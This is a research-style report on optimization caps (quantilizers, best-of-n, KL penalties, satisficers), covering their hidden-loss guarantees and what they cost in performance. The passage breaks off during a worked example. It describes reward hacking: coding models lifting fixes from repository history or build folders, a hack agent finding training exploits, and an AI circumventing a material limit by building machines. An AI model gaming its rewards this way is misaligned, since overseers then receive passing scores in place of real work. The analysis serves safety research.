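# What limits on AI optimization cost in performance, and whether competition will loosen them

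## What an optimization cap is and what it guarantees

An optimization cap is any setting that limits how strongly an AI system selects for high-scoring actions. AI safety researchers proposed caps because AI systems usually work toward a measurable score that only approximates what people want. A system that searches hard for the best score tends to find actions that score well without giving people what they want. A capped system aims for mild optimization, which means pursuing a goal well enough without searching for the most extreme way to achieve it. The wiki article *Mild optimization* illustrates this with an AI that is asked to paint one car pink, does so, and stops.

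The proxy score is the measurable score that the system optimizes. The true value of an action is how good it is by the standard people care about. Hidden loss is the harm an action does that the proxy score does not measure, so in the simplest model, true value equals proxy score minus hidden loss. A loophole is an action that scores well on the proxy but defeats its purpose. Researchers call using a loophole "reward hacking."

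### Why a maximizer finds loopholes

A maximizer takes the action with the highest proxy score among all those it can consider. If the score is accurate for nearly every action but far too high for a few, someone who picked an ordinary action would almost never choose one of those few. A maximizer very probably would, because overestimating an action moves it up the ranking. Considering more actions makes this worse, since each one is another chance for a large error.

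Scores also leave things out. *Edge instantiation*, a wiki article that Eliezer Yudkowsky last edited in 2016, cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that maximizing some features of a solution tends to push the unconstrained features to extreme values. In the article's example, an AI has to fill a cauldron. If its score rises with the amount of water in contact with the cauldron's interior, flooding the building scores higher than pouring in four buckets of water.

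In the article's example, the designers try to prevent the flood by adding a rule that the AI may move no more than 50 kilograms of material, but the AI stays within that limit by building other machines that flood the building for it. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* describes the general pattern. The banned action ranked high because it had some feature that raises the score. The closest permitted action usually shares that feature, so it ranks next and may be just as dangerous.

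Coding models now supply everyday cases. According to *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), developers build many of the training tasks from a reported fault and its published fix in a public code repository. They reset a copy of the repository to its state before the fix and reward the model if its patch passes hidden tests. Training reinforces any patch that passes, whether or not it is a real solution. If the developers leave later history in the copy, the model can look up the answer. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models did this in several ways. On one task a model took the fix from the version history. On another it copied the missing code from a leftover build folder, and on a third it recovered the code from a parallel source directory and repaired the broken imports.

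Patching can still work in a closed setting such as a code repository. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the training team fixed the leaks it knew of, then used a "hack agent" to look for more. The agent found many exploit paths that the team had never seen in training and that its fixes did not cover. The team closed these paths and reran the agent, repeating the process until the agent found no working exploit in any environment. This result holds only against a search about as strong as the hack agent's. A stronger model could find exploits that the agent missed, and outside a sandbox nobody can list all the possible routes.

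*AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates loopholes in the scoring rule, which need a new rule, from loopholes in the environment, which need bug fixes or explicit constraints, but notes that the boundary is fuzzy. An optimization cap can be applied without knowing which kind a loophole is, because it makes the system unlikely to exploit the loophole rather than removing it.

### Four kinds of cap

Most caps start from a base distribution of actions, such as human behaviour or the outputs of a pretrained model, and limit how far the system can depart from it. The idea is that ordinary behaviour, though flawed, seldom exploits loopholes in catastrophic ways.

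Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the **quantilizer** in a 2016 workshop paper, which MIRI's *New paper* summarizes. A quantilizer ranks the actions in the base distribution by score and picks at random from the top fraction q, so q = 0.1 means the top tenth. Lowering q loosens the cap. At q = 1 the quantilizer imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer over the actions in that distribution.

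In **best-of-n** sampling, the operator draws n outputs from a model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Raising n loosens the cap. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that the method is open to reward hacking when the score tracks true value only on the model's typical outputs, because a large n also turns up unusual ones. A variant in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) adds a second setting, λ, that makes the choice among the n draws depend less strictly on the score. As λ falls to zero, the variant becomes ordinary best-of-n.

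**KL penalty.** This cap works during training. The developer rewards the model for its proxy score and charges it for drifting from a reference model, so that training maximizes

average proxy score − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model).

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained model has drifted from the reference model. It is the logarithm of the ratio of an output's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model, averaged over the trained model's outputs. It is zero when the two models are identical. The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence, so lowering β loosens the cap.

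A **satisficer** accepts any action whose expected score reaches a set threshold. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) gives the example of an agent with a target of an expected nine paperclips, which it meets once it is 90% sure it has made ten. Raising the threshold loosens the cap only if the way the satisficer chooses among acceptable actions meets a condition, which the guarantee for quantilizers makes clear.

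### The guarantee for quantilizers

D(a) is the probability of action a under the base distribution, and Q(a) is its probability under the quantilizer. c(a) is the hidden loss of action a, which is zero or more, and k is the average hidden loss when actions are drawn directly from the base distribution.

To build Q, go down the ranking from the best score and stop when the actions passed add up to a base probability of q. Discard everything below. The remaining probabilities add up to q rather than 1, so divide each by q. An action inside the top fraction now has probability D(a)/q, an action outside it has probability zero, and an action that straddles the cutoff gets something in between. For every action, then,

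Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

The quantilizer picks no action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. The bound on hidden loss follows in one line, by multiplying each side by c(a) and adding up over all actions:

average hidden loss under Q = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ D(a)c(a)/q = k/q.

According to MIRI, a 0.1-quantilizer's average hidden loss is at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer's is at most 100 times. To rely on this bound, we need to know only that the base distribution is tolerable with some margin to spare, not what the hidden losses are or where they lie. The bound, k/q, is a worst case, reached when all the hidden loss is in the top fraction. If hidden loss were unrelated to the score, the quantilizer's average would stay at k for every q.

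Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on hidden loss gets a higher average proxy score than a quantilizer. Suppose another strategy picks some action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. If all the hidden loss lies in that action, the base distribution's average loss can still be k, but the other strategy's average exceeds k/q. A strategy that guarantees an average loss of at most k/q, whatever the hidden losses turn out to be, must therefore keep the probability of each action a at or below D(a)/q. The way to get the highest average score under those ceilings is to fill the best-scoring action to its ceiling, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, which produces the quantilizer.

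### What the guarantee assumes

The proof needs c(a) never to fall below zero, meaning that effects the score leaves out may be harmful or neutral but never beneficial. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out what happens without this assumption. Suppose half of all ordinary actions do unscored good worth 10 units and the other half do unscored harm worth 10. Although the base average is zero, if the harmful half scores higher, a 0.5-quantilizer picks only harmful actions and loses 10 units every time. Carey's general bound for unscored benefits of at most b per action is k/q + b(1 − q)/q, which gives 10 here.

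That bound disappears when unscored benefits have no upper limit. Carey shows that if unscored harm is limited and unscored benefit is not, either plain maximizing or plain imitation gives the best guarantee. If neither has a limit, only imitation has any guarantee. How often real tasks meet Taylor's assumption is a matter of judgement. The assumption seems reasonable for a narrow job where people have scored most of what they value and the main worry is side effects. It is harder to defend for decisions with large and complex consequences, and MIRI's own summary lists as a weakness of the design cases where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

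MIRI also lists repeated decisions as a problem. The factor 1/q applies to a single draw. An agent that quantilizes two decisions separately can pick a particular pair of actions up to 1/q² times as often as the base distribution would. For q = 1/8, that is up to 64 times as often, compared with up to 8 times if the agent quantilized the pair as a whole. If the losses from separate decisions add up, the total still stays within 1/q times the base total. The danger comes from harm that depends on a combination of actions, such as a market crash caused by a long series of individually ordinary trades.

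The theorem applies to the exact base distribution, but a real system learns an approximation from a limited set of examples. Carey, who tested quantilizers on three simulated control tasks, notes that errors in that approximation can undermine the guarantee.

### A worked example

In one example, a task has a single loophole, which has the highest proxy score of any action. It comes up once in 100,000 draws from the base distribution and does 1,000,000 units of hidden damage. No other action does hidden damage, so k is 1,000,000/100,000 = 10 units. Because the loophole ranks first, a quantilizer picks it with probability D(a)/q, capped at 1. Best-of-n picks it if any of the n draws produces it.

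| Quantile setting q | Chance that the quantilizer picks the loophole | Average hidden loss | Chance under best-of-n, with n = 1/q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 | about 1 in 100 |
| 0.00001 | always | 1,000,000 | about 63 in 100 |

The average hidden loss equals k/q in every row, so this is the worst case the theorem allows. The size of the loophole's lead over the other actions makes no difference, because a quantilizer picks from the actions in its top fraction in proportion to how common they are in the base distribution.

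Best-of-n follows the quantilizer closely because it can only keep an action that one of the n draws produced, and the chance of drawing action a at least once is at most n × D(a). Its average hidden loss is therefore at most n × k, the same ceiling as for a quantilizer with q = 1/n. By Taylor's optimality result, that quantilizer's average proxy score is at least as high as best-of-n's.

A KL penalty gives weaker protection, because it limits an average. Raising the loophole's probability from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, a ten-thousandfold increase, adds a divergence of only about 0.83 (using natural logarithms) if the other actions keep their relative frequencies. A quantilizer with the same divergence has a q of about 0.44 and would pick the loophole about once in 44,000 draws. Whether training under a KL penalty raises the loophole's probability that much depends on the scores. The policy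 with the best trade-off between score and divergence multiplies each output's base probability by exp(score/β), then rescales the results so they add up to 1. If the other actions all score about the same, the loophole's probability reaches 1 in 10 once it outscores them by about 9.3 times β. A loophole with a high enough score can therefore become likely under any fixed β.

Divergence is therefore a poor common scale for comparing caps. For best-of-n, researchers often quote a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.4 at n = 10. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives this as an upper bound, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the true divergence can be arbitrarily far below it. For instance, best-of-n does not change a model that always gives the same answer, so the true divergence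 stays at zero while the formula's value rises with n.

Every row of the table also depends on the loophole being rare in the base distribution. If it is common, a cap gives little protection. For example, a top-scoring loophole that makes up 5% of base draws accounts for half of a 0.1-quantilizer's choices. This matters if the base is a current language model. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested frontier models in small grid worlds without training them on the task, and the models already earned high visible reward while doing poorly on safety objectives that the reward left out.

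### Thresholds and the quantile setting

A satisficer has the same guarantee as a quantilizer if it draws actions from the base distribution and takes the first one that meets its threshold. It then chooses each acceptable action in proportion to its base probability, as a quantilizer does, with q equal to the share of base draws that pass. In the worked example, a threshold that one draw in ten passes is equivalent to q = 0.1, and the satisficer takes the loophole once in 10,000 choices. If the threshold is raised until only one draw in 1,000 passes, it takes the loophole once in 100 choices. If the threshold is higher than the score of every honest action, it always takes the loophole.

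*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) defines its version of a quantilizer by a reward threshold. The agent visits every state of its environment, then picks one at random, with equal probability, from those whose observed reward reaches the threshold, and stays there. If at most five states have a falsely high observed reward and 100 states reach the threshold, the agent ends up in one of those five at most 5% of the time. With a stricter threshold that only ten states reach, the limit rises to 50%.

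A quantilizer's q stays where the operator set it, but a fixed threshold implies a different q for each task. If half of all base draws pass on an easy task, q is 0.5 and the cap is tight. On a hard task where one draw in a million passes, the same threshold implies q = 0.000001, which is a much looser cap.

A satisficer that chooses among acceptable actions in any other way has no such guarantee. *Mild optimization* describes an agent that may adopt any plan with at least a 0.95 chance of producing a pink car. A plan with a 0.99999999 chance also qualifies, however extreme its means, and the rule does not favor a more modest one. If the agent takes the highest-scoring acceptable action, it is a maximizer. Even if it takes the first acceptable action it finds, an earlier step may have already optimized. *Edge instantiation* gives the example of a component that happens to minimize its own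 use of disk space when proposing plans, and so proposes an extreme plan. Armstrong adds that a satisficer may meet its target by turning itself into a maximizer.

Capping an agent's score does not limit how hard it searches for ways to do better. Suppose an agent scores 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. A second pink car would not raise its score, but the agent can always raise its expected score by making it slightly more certain that the first car is pink, and there may be no limit to the resources it could spend on that.

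*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies a threshold rule to language models. It proposes that, past a certain point, a higher score on a quality such as harmlessness no longer matters much to people, and that a system need only clear a threshold on such secondary objectives, for example −12 on one reward model's scale. This may well describe what users want, but the rule is a cap with a k/q guarantee only if the system samples the passing answers in proportion to their base probabilities.

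An operator who sets q at 0.1 instead of 0.001 lowers the upper bound on hidden loss a hundredfold, but accepts typical results from the top tenth of ordinary behaviour instead of the top thousandth. Whether such a setting would last in practice depends on how much a tighter cap reduces performance and who would have reason to loosen it.

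## How much performance a cap gives up

The performance a cap gives up is the difference between the score a system would reach without it and the score it reaches with it. For a quantilizer, that loss depends mainly on how rare the best actions are in the base distribution. Setting q at 0.1 gives up almost nothing if one in five actions drawn from that distribution is about as good as the best, but nearly everything if only one in a billion is any good. When the score is an inaccurate proxy, the real loss is smaller, because part of the score given up had no real value.

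### Normal and heavy-tailed payoffs

If the scores of ordinary actions follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), a quantilizer's average score is the mean of the top fraction q of that distribution. This mean is above the base average by a number of standard deviations equal to the height of the standard normal curve at the cutoff, divided by q.

Payoffs are more uneven under a Pareto distribution, where a few actions account for much of the total. With an exponent of 1.5 and a minimum of 1, the share of actions with payoffs above x is x^(−1.5). The cutoff for the top fraction q is therefore q^(−2/3). The average payoff above any cutoff is three times the cutoff, so the quantilizer averages 3 × q^(−2/3).

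| Quantile setting q | Normal scores: standard deviations above the base average | Pareto payoff: average | Ceiling on average hidden loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0 | 3 | k |
| 0.1 | 1.755 | 14 | 10k |
| 0.01 | 2.665 | 65 | 100k |
| 0.001 | 3.367 | 300 | 1,000k |
| 0.0001 | 3.958 | 1,390 | 10,000k |

When scores are normally distributed, each tenfold loosening of the cap raises the average less than the one before. Going from imitation to q = 0.1 adds about 1.75 standard deviations, and the next three steps add 0.91, 0.70 and 0.59, but the ceiling on hidden loss grows tenfold each time. With the Pareto payoff, each step multiplies the average by about 4.6.

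The difference is even clearer in comparison with an uncapped system. A maximizer that picks the best of a million draws from the bell curve averages about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean, so a quantilizer at q = 0.01 keeps 55% of the gain. On the Pareto payoff, the same maximizer averages about 26,800, and the quantilizer keeps about 0.2% of that.

Even with Pareto scores, the maximum hidden loss eventually exceeds the payoff as the cap loosens. If the base distribution's average hidden loss is 0.2 units, the worst-case net result is about 12 at q = 0.1, 45 at q = 0.01 and 100 at q = 0.001, but −608 at q = 0.0001. A cautious operator therefore has good reason to loosen this cap a long way and then stop. With normal scores and an average hidden loss of 0.01 standard deviations, loosening the cap from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the worst-case net result only from 1.65 to 1.67, and loosening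 it further to 0.001 lowers the result to −6.6.

Scores tend to follow a bell curve when they are the sum of many small, fairly independent contributions. The quality of a routine report or a reply to a customer probably follows this pattern, since the best version is only somewhat better than a good one. Heavy tails are more likely where advantages multiply or where one discovery decides the result, as with start-up investments, drug candidates and research directions. The same job can include both kinds of task, such as writing up an experiment, which is closer to the bell curve, and choosing which experiment to run, which is closer to the heavy tail.

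Many tasks fit neither curve because the result either passes or fails. If the base distribution succeeds with probability p, a quantilizer succeeds with probability p/q when q is larger than p, and every time otherwise. If an ordinary attempt at a repair works one time in five, q = 0.5 gives a 40% success rate and q = 0.2 gives 100%. Loosening the cap further by lowering q adds risk without raising the success rate.

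### Selection measured in bits

q can also be expressed in bits of selection. Each halving of q adds one bit, so a quantilizer has about log2(1/q) bits, or 3.3 at q = 0.1, about 10 at q = 0.001 and about 20 at q = 0.000001. Some critics have argued from this that a quantilizer is just an optimizer whose output is limited to that many bits.

The critics argue that a quantilizer and an optimizer with restricted output can each do about as well as the other. Suppose a fixed random-number generator produces a long list of strategies from the base distribution. About one in 1,024 belongs to the top fraction used by a quantilizer with q = 1/1,024, so the first several thousand will almost certainly include one. An optimizer can name that strategy's position in a little over 10 bits, plus a fixed number of bits to describe the list, and so does about as well as the quantilizer. Conversely, suppose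 an optimizer may output any 10-bit instruction, and a random strategy carries out a given instruction about once in 1,024 draws. The best instruction then already makes up about 1/1,024 of the base distribution, so a quantilizer with a slightly smaller q does at least as well. The critics conclude that quantilizing has the same weaknesses as confining an AI by restricting its output.

The usual reply is that how much performance a cap gives up depends on the base distribution. The second half of the argument assumes a base that resembles random programs, in which short instructions are common because they are short. A humanoid robot that sends random signals to its motors will nearly always lie twitching on the floor, and q would have to be astronomically small before the robot made a cup of coffee. If the base distribution instead imitates people who steer the robot by joystick and succeed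 half the time, q = 0.25, or two bits of selection, produces coffee every time. The number of bits measures how far a system moves from its base, so it is little help in predicting what the system can do unless the base is specified.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection in *Mild optimization* still holds despite this reply. If very good long-run outcomes are very improbable as things stand, a quantilizer would tend to fall short of them because of the rule that protects against disaster. Quantilizing amounts to assuming that an adversary can make any improbable outcome terrible, so a quantilizer avoids narrowing the future too far, even toward very valuable outcomes.

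The arithmetic supports the objection. If one base plan in ten billion leads to some excellent outcome, a quantilizer at q = 0.01 reaches it at most once in 100 million choices. An agent that quantilized ten successive decisions at q = 0.1 could in principle make the right sequence ten billion times as likely, but it could also make a harmful sequence more likely by the same factor. The objection is therefore strong when a quantilizer is meant to steer the long-run future, but weak when the task is one that people already complete now and then.

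### Repeated sampling as an estimate of the cost

Researchers often test language models by drawing k answers to each problem and recording the share of problems with at least one correct answer, called pass@k. Where a program can check the answers, pass@k is a fair estimate of what a quantilizer with q = 1/k could reach, because k independent draws come close to the quantilizer, as with best-of-n. If each draw succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is at least about 63% of the quantilizer's chance of success.

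How fast pass@k rises depends on the hardest problems. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) averages the formula over a distribution of success rates and shows that, if the distribution follows a power law near zero, the unsolved share shrinks in proportion to k^(−α) for large k. The exponent α is small when many problems have success rates near zero. According to *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026), halving the unsolved share then takes 2^(1/α) times as many draws. If α = 0.3, an operator would have to loosen the cap about tenfold to halve the failures. If the model's success rate on some problems is zero, no setting of q will solve them.

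*Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (Epoch AI, 2025) provides a measured curve for FrontierMath, the research group's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's GPT-5 attempted 290 problems 32 times each.

| Attempts k | Corresponding q | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 29% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 35% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 39% |
| 8 | 0.125 | 43% |
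| 16 | 0.0625 | 45% |
| 32 | 0.031 | 46% |

On these figures, tightening q from 1/32 to 1/8 lowers performance by three percentage points, and tightening it all the way to imitation lowers it by 17. Epoch AI then picked ten problems that GPT-5 had never solved and gave it 100 more attempts at each, and it solved none. This test can't show that GPT-5 has no chance of solving them, because a problem it solves once in 10,000 attempts would probably have gone unsolved too.

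Such a curve also doesn't show the value of a much looser cap. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) proves that n attempts per problem determine only the first n moments of the distribution of difficulty: the averages of the success rate raised to the powers 1 to n. Many distributions share those moments but give different values of pass@k for k greater than n, however many problems are tested. Any estimate for q well below 1/n therefore depends partly on an assumption about how success rates are distributed among the hardest problems.

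For software, the evidence suggests that a fairly tight cap would give up little performance. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six frontier models for the UK government's AI Security Institute. They let the models submit up to 999 answers in one attempt at a task, and counted the task as solved if any answer was right. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real software engineering tasks, resubmitting raised the share of tasks solved by 14.4 percentage points over the first submission, and three or four submissions were enough for 90% of that gain. On TerminalBench, which tests work at a computer's command line, the gain was 10.4 percentage points. Models needed five submissions for 90% of it with feedback on whether each answer was correct, and 14 without feedback.

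These counts translate only loosely into values of q, because a model that resubmits has seen its earlier answers and can build on them. Still, most of the benefit of selection on SWE-Bench Pro appears to be reached at around q = 1/4. Longer search was more useful on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, where it took 12 or 13 submissions to reach 90% of a 17.3-point gain.

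McFadyen and colleagues also varied the budget of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Nearly doubling the usual upper budget on SWE-Bench Pro added 0.3 points. On FrontierMath, a tenfold increase added 11.7 points on average, but the test used only 12 problems and results varied widely between models. Resubmitting on FrontierMath added 6.4 points. Hard mathematics seems to benefit more from longer work on one attempt than from choosing among several.

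A limit on q restricts the choice among finished attempts but does not limit the effort within each attempt. A long attempt may itself contain a good deal of search, as when a model tries several approaches and discards all but one, so a "single draw" from a modern agent is already partly optimized.

### Does training reach beyond the base model's samples?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check, and reinforces the attempts that pass. Researchers disagree about whether this creates new abilities. If it only makes the model more likely to give answers it already gave occasionally, a quantilizer over the earlier model could match the trained model at some moderate q. If it does create new abilities, a cap tied to the earlier model gives them up.

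Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found evidence for the first view. They compared models trained with reinforcement learning to their base versions on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models did better on one attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts at each problem. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version within 128 attempts. In one training run, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems, while the share the model could solve within 256 attempts fell.

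Lucky guesses could have inflated the base models' results, since a wrong derivation sometimes ends in the right number. Yue and colleagues therefore read the models' reasoning on the hardest problems they had solved. The base model had at least one sound derivation for 24 of 25 school mathematics problems. Guessing is much less of a worry for code, where a solution has to pass a whole set of tests.

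With all six training algorithms tested, the trained model's accuracy on one attempt stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. A selector with a reliable checker and a q near 1/256 would therefore have solved far more of these problems than the trained model did in one attempt. But the selector would have needed up to 256 draws per problem and a checker at the time of use, while the trained model needs only one draw and no checker. Much of the benefit of training is speed, which a comparison of solved problems doesn't measure.

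Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, attribute the limit to the training method. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and training compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If every attempt fails, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. To fix this, they first identify the problems a model cannot solve in 256 attempts. They then train it on a teacher's worked solutions to 10 problems it barely solves and 10 that are slightly too hard for it, before applying reinforcement learning. Across five models, three rounds of this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

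The worked solutions came from outside, so this result fits another finding by Yue and colleagues, that distillation (training one model on another's reasoning) does widen the range of problems a model can solve. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes the stronger claim that reinforcement learning alone can do this, because making a model reliable at sub-tasks it can already solve lets it produce long chains of reasoning that were absent before.

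Training that only sharpens existing skills can still produce what is in practice a new ability, which brings the two sides closer together. Epoch AI gives the example of a ten-step problem where a model gets each step right half the time. The model solves the whole problem about once in 1,024 attempts, so anyone who draws 100 samples will probably conclude that it cannot. If training raises the success rate per step to 90%, the model solves the problem 35% of the time. Yue and colleagues concede that with an astronomically large number of samples, even random text would contain the right answer.

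How much performance a cap gives up depends on the size of these probabilities. On the ten-step problem, a quantilizer at q = 0.01 over the earlier model would succeed about 10% of the time, against 35% for a single draw from the trained model. Caps tied to a model from before reinforcement learning are therefore likely to give up little performance on short problems and a lot on long ones. The experiments on both sides used fairly small models, up to 32 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the size of the effect in frontier models.

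### Why a stronger base makes the same q cheaper

The step arithmetic also explains why a given cap gives up less performance as models improve. Naskręcki's *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem* describes 11 independent attempts at a problem with seven conceptual steps. Only one attempt reached the right answer, although together they covered most of the solution. If the steps were independent and equally hard, one success in 11 would mean a 71% success rate per step. A model with a 90% success rate per step would solve the problem 48% of the time, and a quantilizer over that model could succeed nearly always at q = 0.5. A quantilizer over the weaker model would need a q of about 0.09 to succeed as often.

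FrontierMath scores have moved in this way. GPT-5 solved 46% of the problems in the benchmark's first three tiers when it had 32 attempts. GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI released in the spring of 2026, solved 50% in a single run, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Plain imitation of the later model thus beats strong selection from the earlier one. (The later model also spends more computation on each answer, so some of the improvement may be search of another kind.)

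The same thing happened with individual problems on Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro scored 13% on one run and 17% over two runs. Before GPT-5.2 Pro, models had solved 13 of the 48 problems at least once, counting every run of every model. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of those 13 in one run, along with four others. Rare successes became common within one generation of models, and models have continued to improve since.

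The pattern extends beyond mathematics. On five of the six benchmarks that McFadyen and colleagues analysed task by task, newer models were more consistent at the tasks they could solve at all. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) also derives, in a simplified linear model, that training can change how much repeated sampling helps. In that model, the chance that all k tries fail depends on training as well as on k.

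Access to tools can shift the base distribution in the same way. ChatGPT Agent, the only system in Epoch AI's 2025 comparison that could search the web, solved 14 problems that no other system had solved in any run. Repeated sampling helped less, as GPT-5's 32 runs added only one such problem.

Training that raises a base's scores may also raise its average hidden loss, k, which would raise the ceiling on harm, k/q, for any given q. Suppose a new base performs as well at q = 0.1 as the old one did at q = 0.01. The operator can tighten the cap tenfold without losing performance, but the ceiling falls only if k has grown by less than a factor of ten.

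### A discovery far out in the tail

Some results are so rare that even a very loose cap over an ordinary base would rule them out. The Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, concerned maps that use polynomials to turn one list of complex numbers into another of the same length. It held that if such a map can be undone near every point, it can be undone as a whole by another polynomial map. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three variables. According to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, Alpöge found it with the company's model Fable 5.

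The mathematician Terence Tao explained why the counterexample looks so improbable in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog *What's new*. It has degree seven, and a general polynomial of that degree in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust, but 1,329 coefficients of a certain determinant must all be zero for the counterexample to work. Tao judged the map "highly unlikely to be located by brute force."

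The map has three such polynomials, with 360 coefficients in total, and in Alpöge's example every coefficient is a whole number between −12 and 12. Drawing each coefficient at random from that range would produce this map about once in 10^503 tries. Other counterexamples exist, but far too few to make a random search practical. Specifying the map takes about 1,670 bits, while about two bits capture most of the gain on SWE-Bench Pro.

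However, random polynomials are the wrong base distribution for judging Fable. Mathematicians later found a geometric explanation for the counterexample. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic splits into three linear factors, so three different pairs give the same product, and the multiplication has no global inverse. With some adjustments, this multiplication map becomes the counterexample, although Tao still has no fully satisfactory geometric reason why the last adjustment works. A search among maps with this kind of structure is far more likely to succeed than a search among random ones.

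The performance a cap would have given up therefore depends on how often Fable would arrive at such a map if asked the same question again. If it would do so once in 50 attempts, a quantilizer at q = 0.02 would have given up nothing. If it would do so once in a billion, a quantilizer at q = 0.001 would have had a one-in-a-million chance of finding the map, so the cap would in effect have prevented the discovery.

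There was also little reason to cap this search, because a wrong candidate would have wasted only a few minutes. Anyone can confirm the counterexample with a short calculation showing that the map's Jacobian determinant is −2 and that it sends three points to the same place. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) also verified it with a proof-checking program in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. The performance a cap gives up is hardest to estimate where the best actions are about as rare as this counterexample and nobody can check the consequences before acting, as with an untested medical treatment or a change to a country's financial system.

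### Targets that the user sets

The performance loss takes a different form if the system aims at a stated result instead of a high rank. Dima, Fischer, Heitzig and a fourth co-author (2024) designed agents of this kind in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*. The user gives the agent an "aspiration", a range of acceptable average totals on one or more measures. A shopper might ask for ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, at no more than one euro each. The agent does not try to maximize any of the measures.

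The agent needs a model of its environment to estimate which average results it can still reach after each possible action. Suppose there is one measure, the attainable averages run from 0 to 100, and the user asks for 60. The agent freely picks a candidate action and finds that, whatever it does afterwards, the result will average between 70 and 100. It pairs this with a counteracting action that leads to an average between 0 and 40. It then takes the first action with probability 2/3 and aims for 70 afterwards, or takes the second with probability 1/3 and aims for 40, which gives an overall average of 60. The agent repeats this procedure at every step. If the original aspiration was attainable, the algorithm guarantees that the expected total will fall within it.

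Such an agent fully meets the user's request, but its result is 40 points out of 100 below the best attainable, a gap the user chose. Because the request is below 100, which only maximizing could achieve, the agent has many acceptable ways to act. Dima and colleagues propose using this freedom to make it safer. The agent might favour actions that make the result more predictable, stay close to a default policy, or keep it out of situations from which it could cause disorder in its surroundings. The researchers advise against minimizing unpredictability, deviation from the default or potential disorder outright, since that would bring back hard optimization. They prefer a random choice weighted toward the safer options.

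A common objection to satisficers is that a request for "at least 60" also permits maximizing. Aspirations partly address this because they can have an upper limit. Even when the user sets no upper limit, the algorithm usually narrows the target range as it runs, so later targets may be below the maximum.

The guarantee covers only the average. An agent that scores 0 half the time and 120 the other half has met a target of 60, unless the user also asks for low variance. The guarantee also depends on an accurate model of a finite environment in which no situation recurs, conditions far from those of most real work. The k/q bound does not apply to this agent, because it does not choose among acceptable actions in proportion to how common they are in a base distribution.

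Choosing the target is easy when the user knows what a finished job looks like, such as a program that passes its tests or ten pieces of fruit within budget. It is much harder when payoffs are heavy-tailed. Someone who faces the Pareto payoff and knows that ordinary attempts average 3 might ask for 14, get it, and never learn that 300 was possible.

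## When stronger optimization makes real results worse

So far, this report has measured the performance lost to a cap as a drop in proxy score. But people want true value, and a system that keeps raising the proxy score can begin to lower true value, which researchers call overoptimization. If true value peaks while the proxy score is still rising, a cap set at that peak lowers the proxy score without sacrificing true value. This is the strongest argument that modest caps reduce performance little, but it holds only where such a peak exists and operators can find it.

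### A task with three possible answers

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand, in which a model answers a prompt in one of three ways.

| Answer | Base probability | True value | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy gives 60% of its weight to true value and 40% to a worthless feature that raters reward. Answer C has so much of this feature that it ranks first, although it is the worst of the three. A developer who tested the proxy on ordinary outputs would probably be satisfied with it, because C is rare and the correlation between proxy score and true value is about 0.88.

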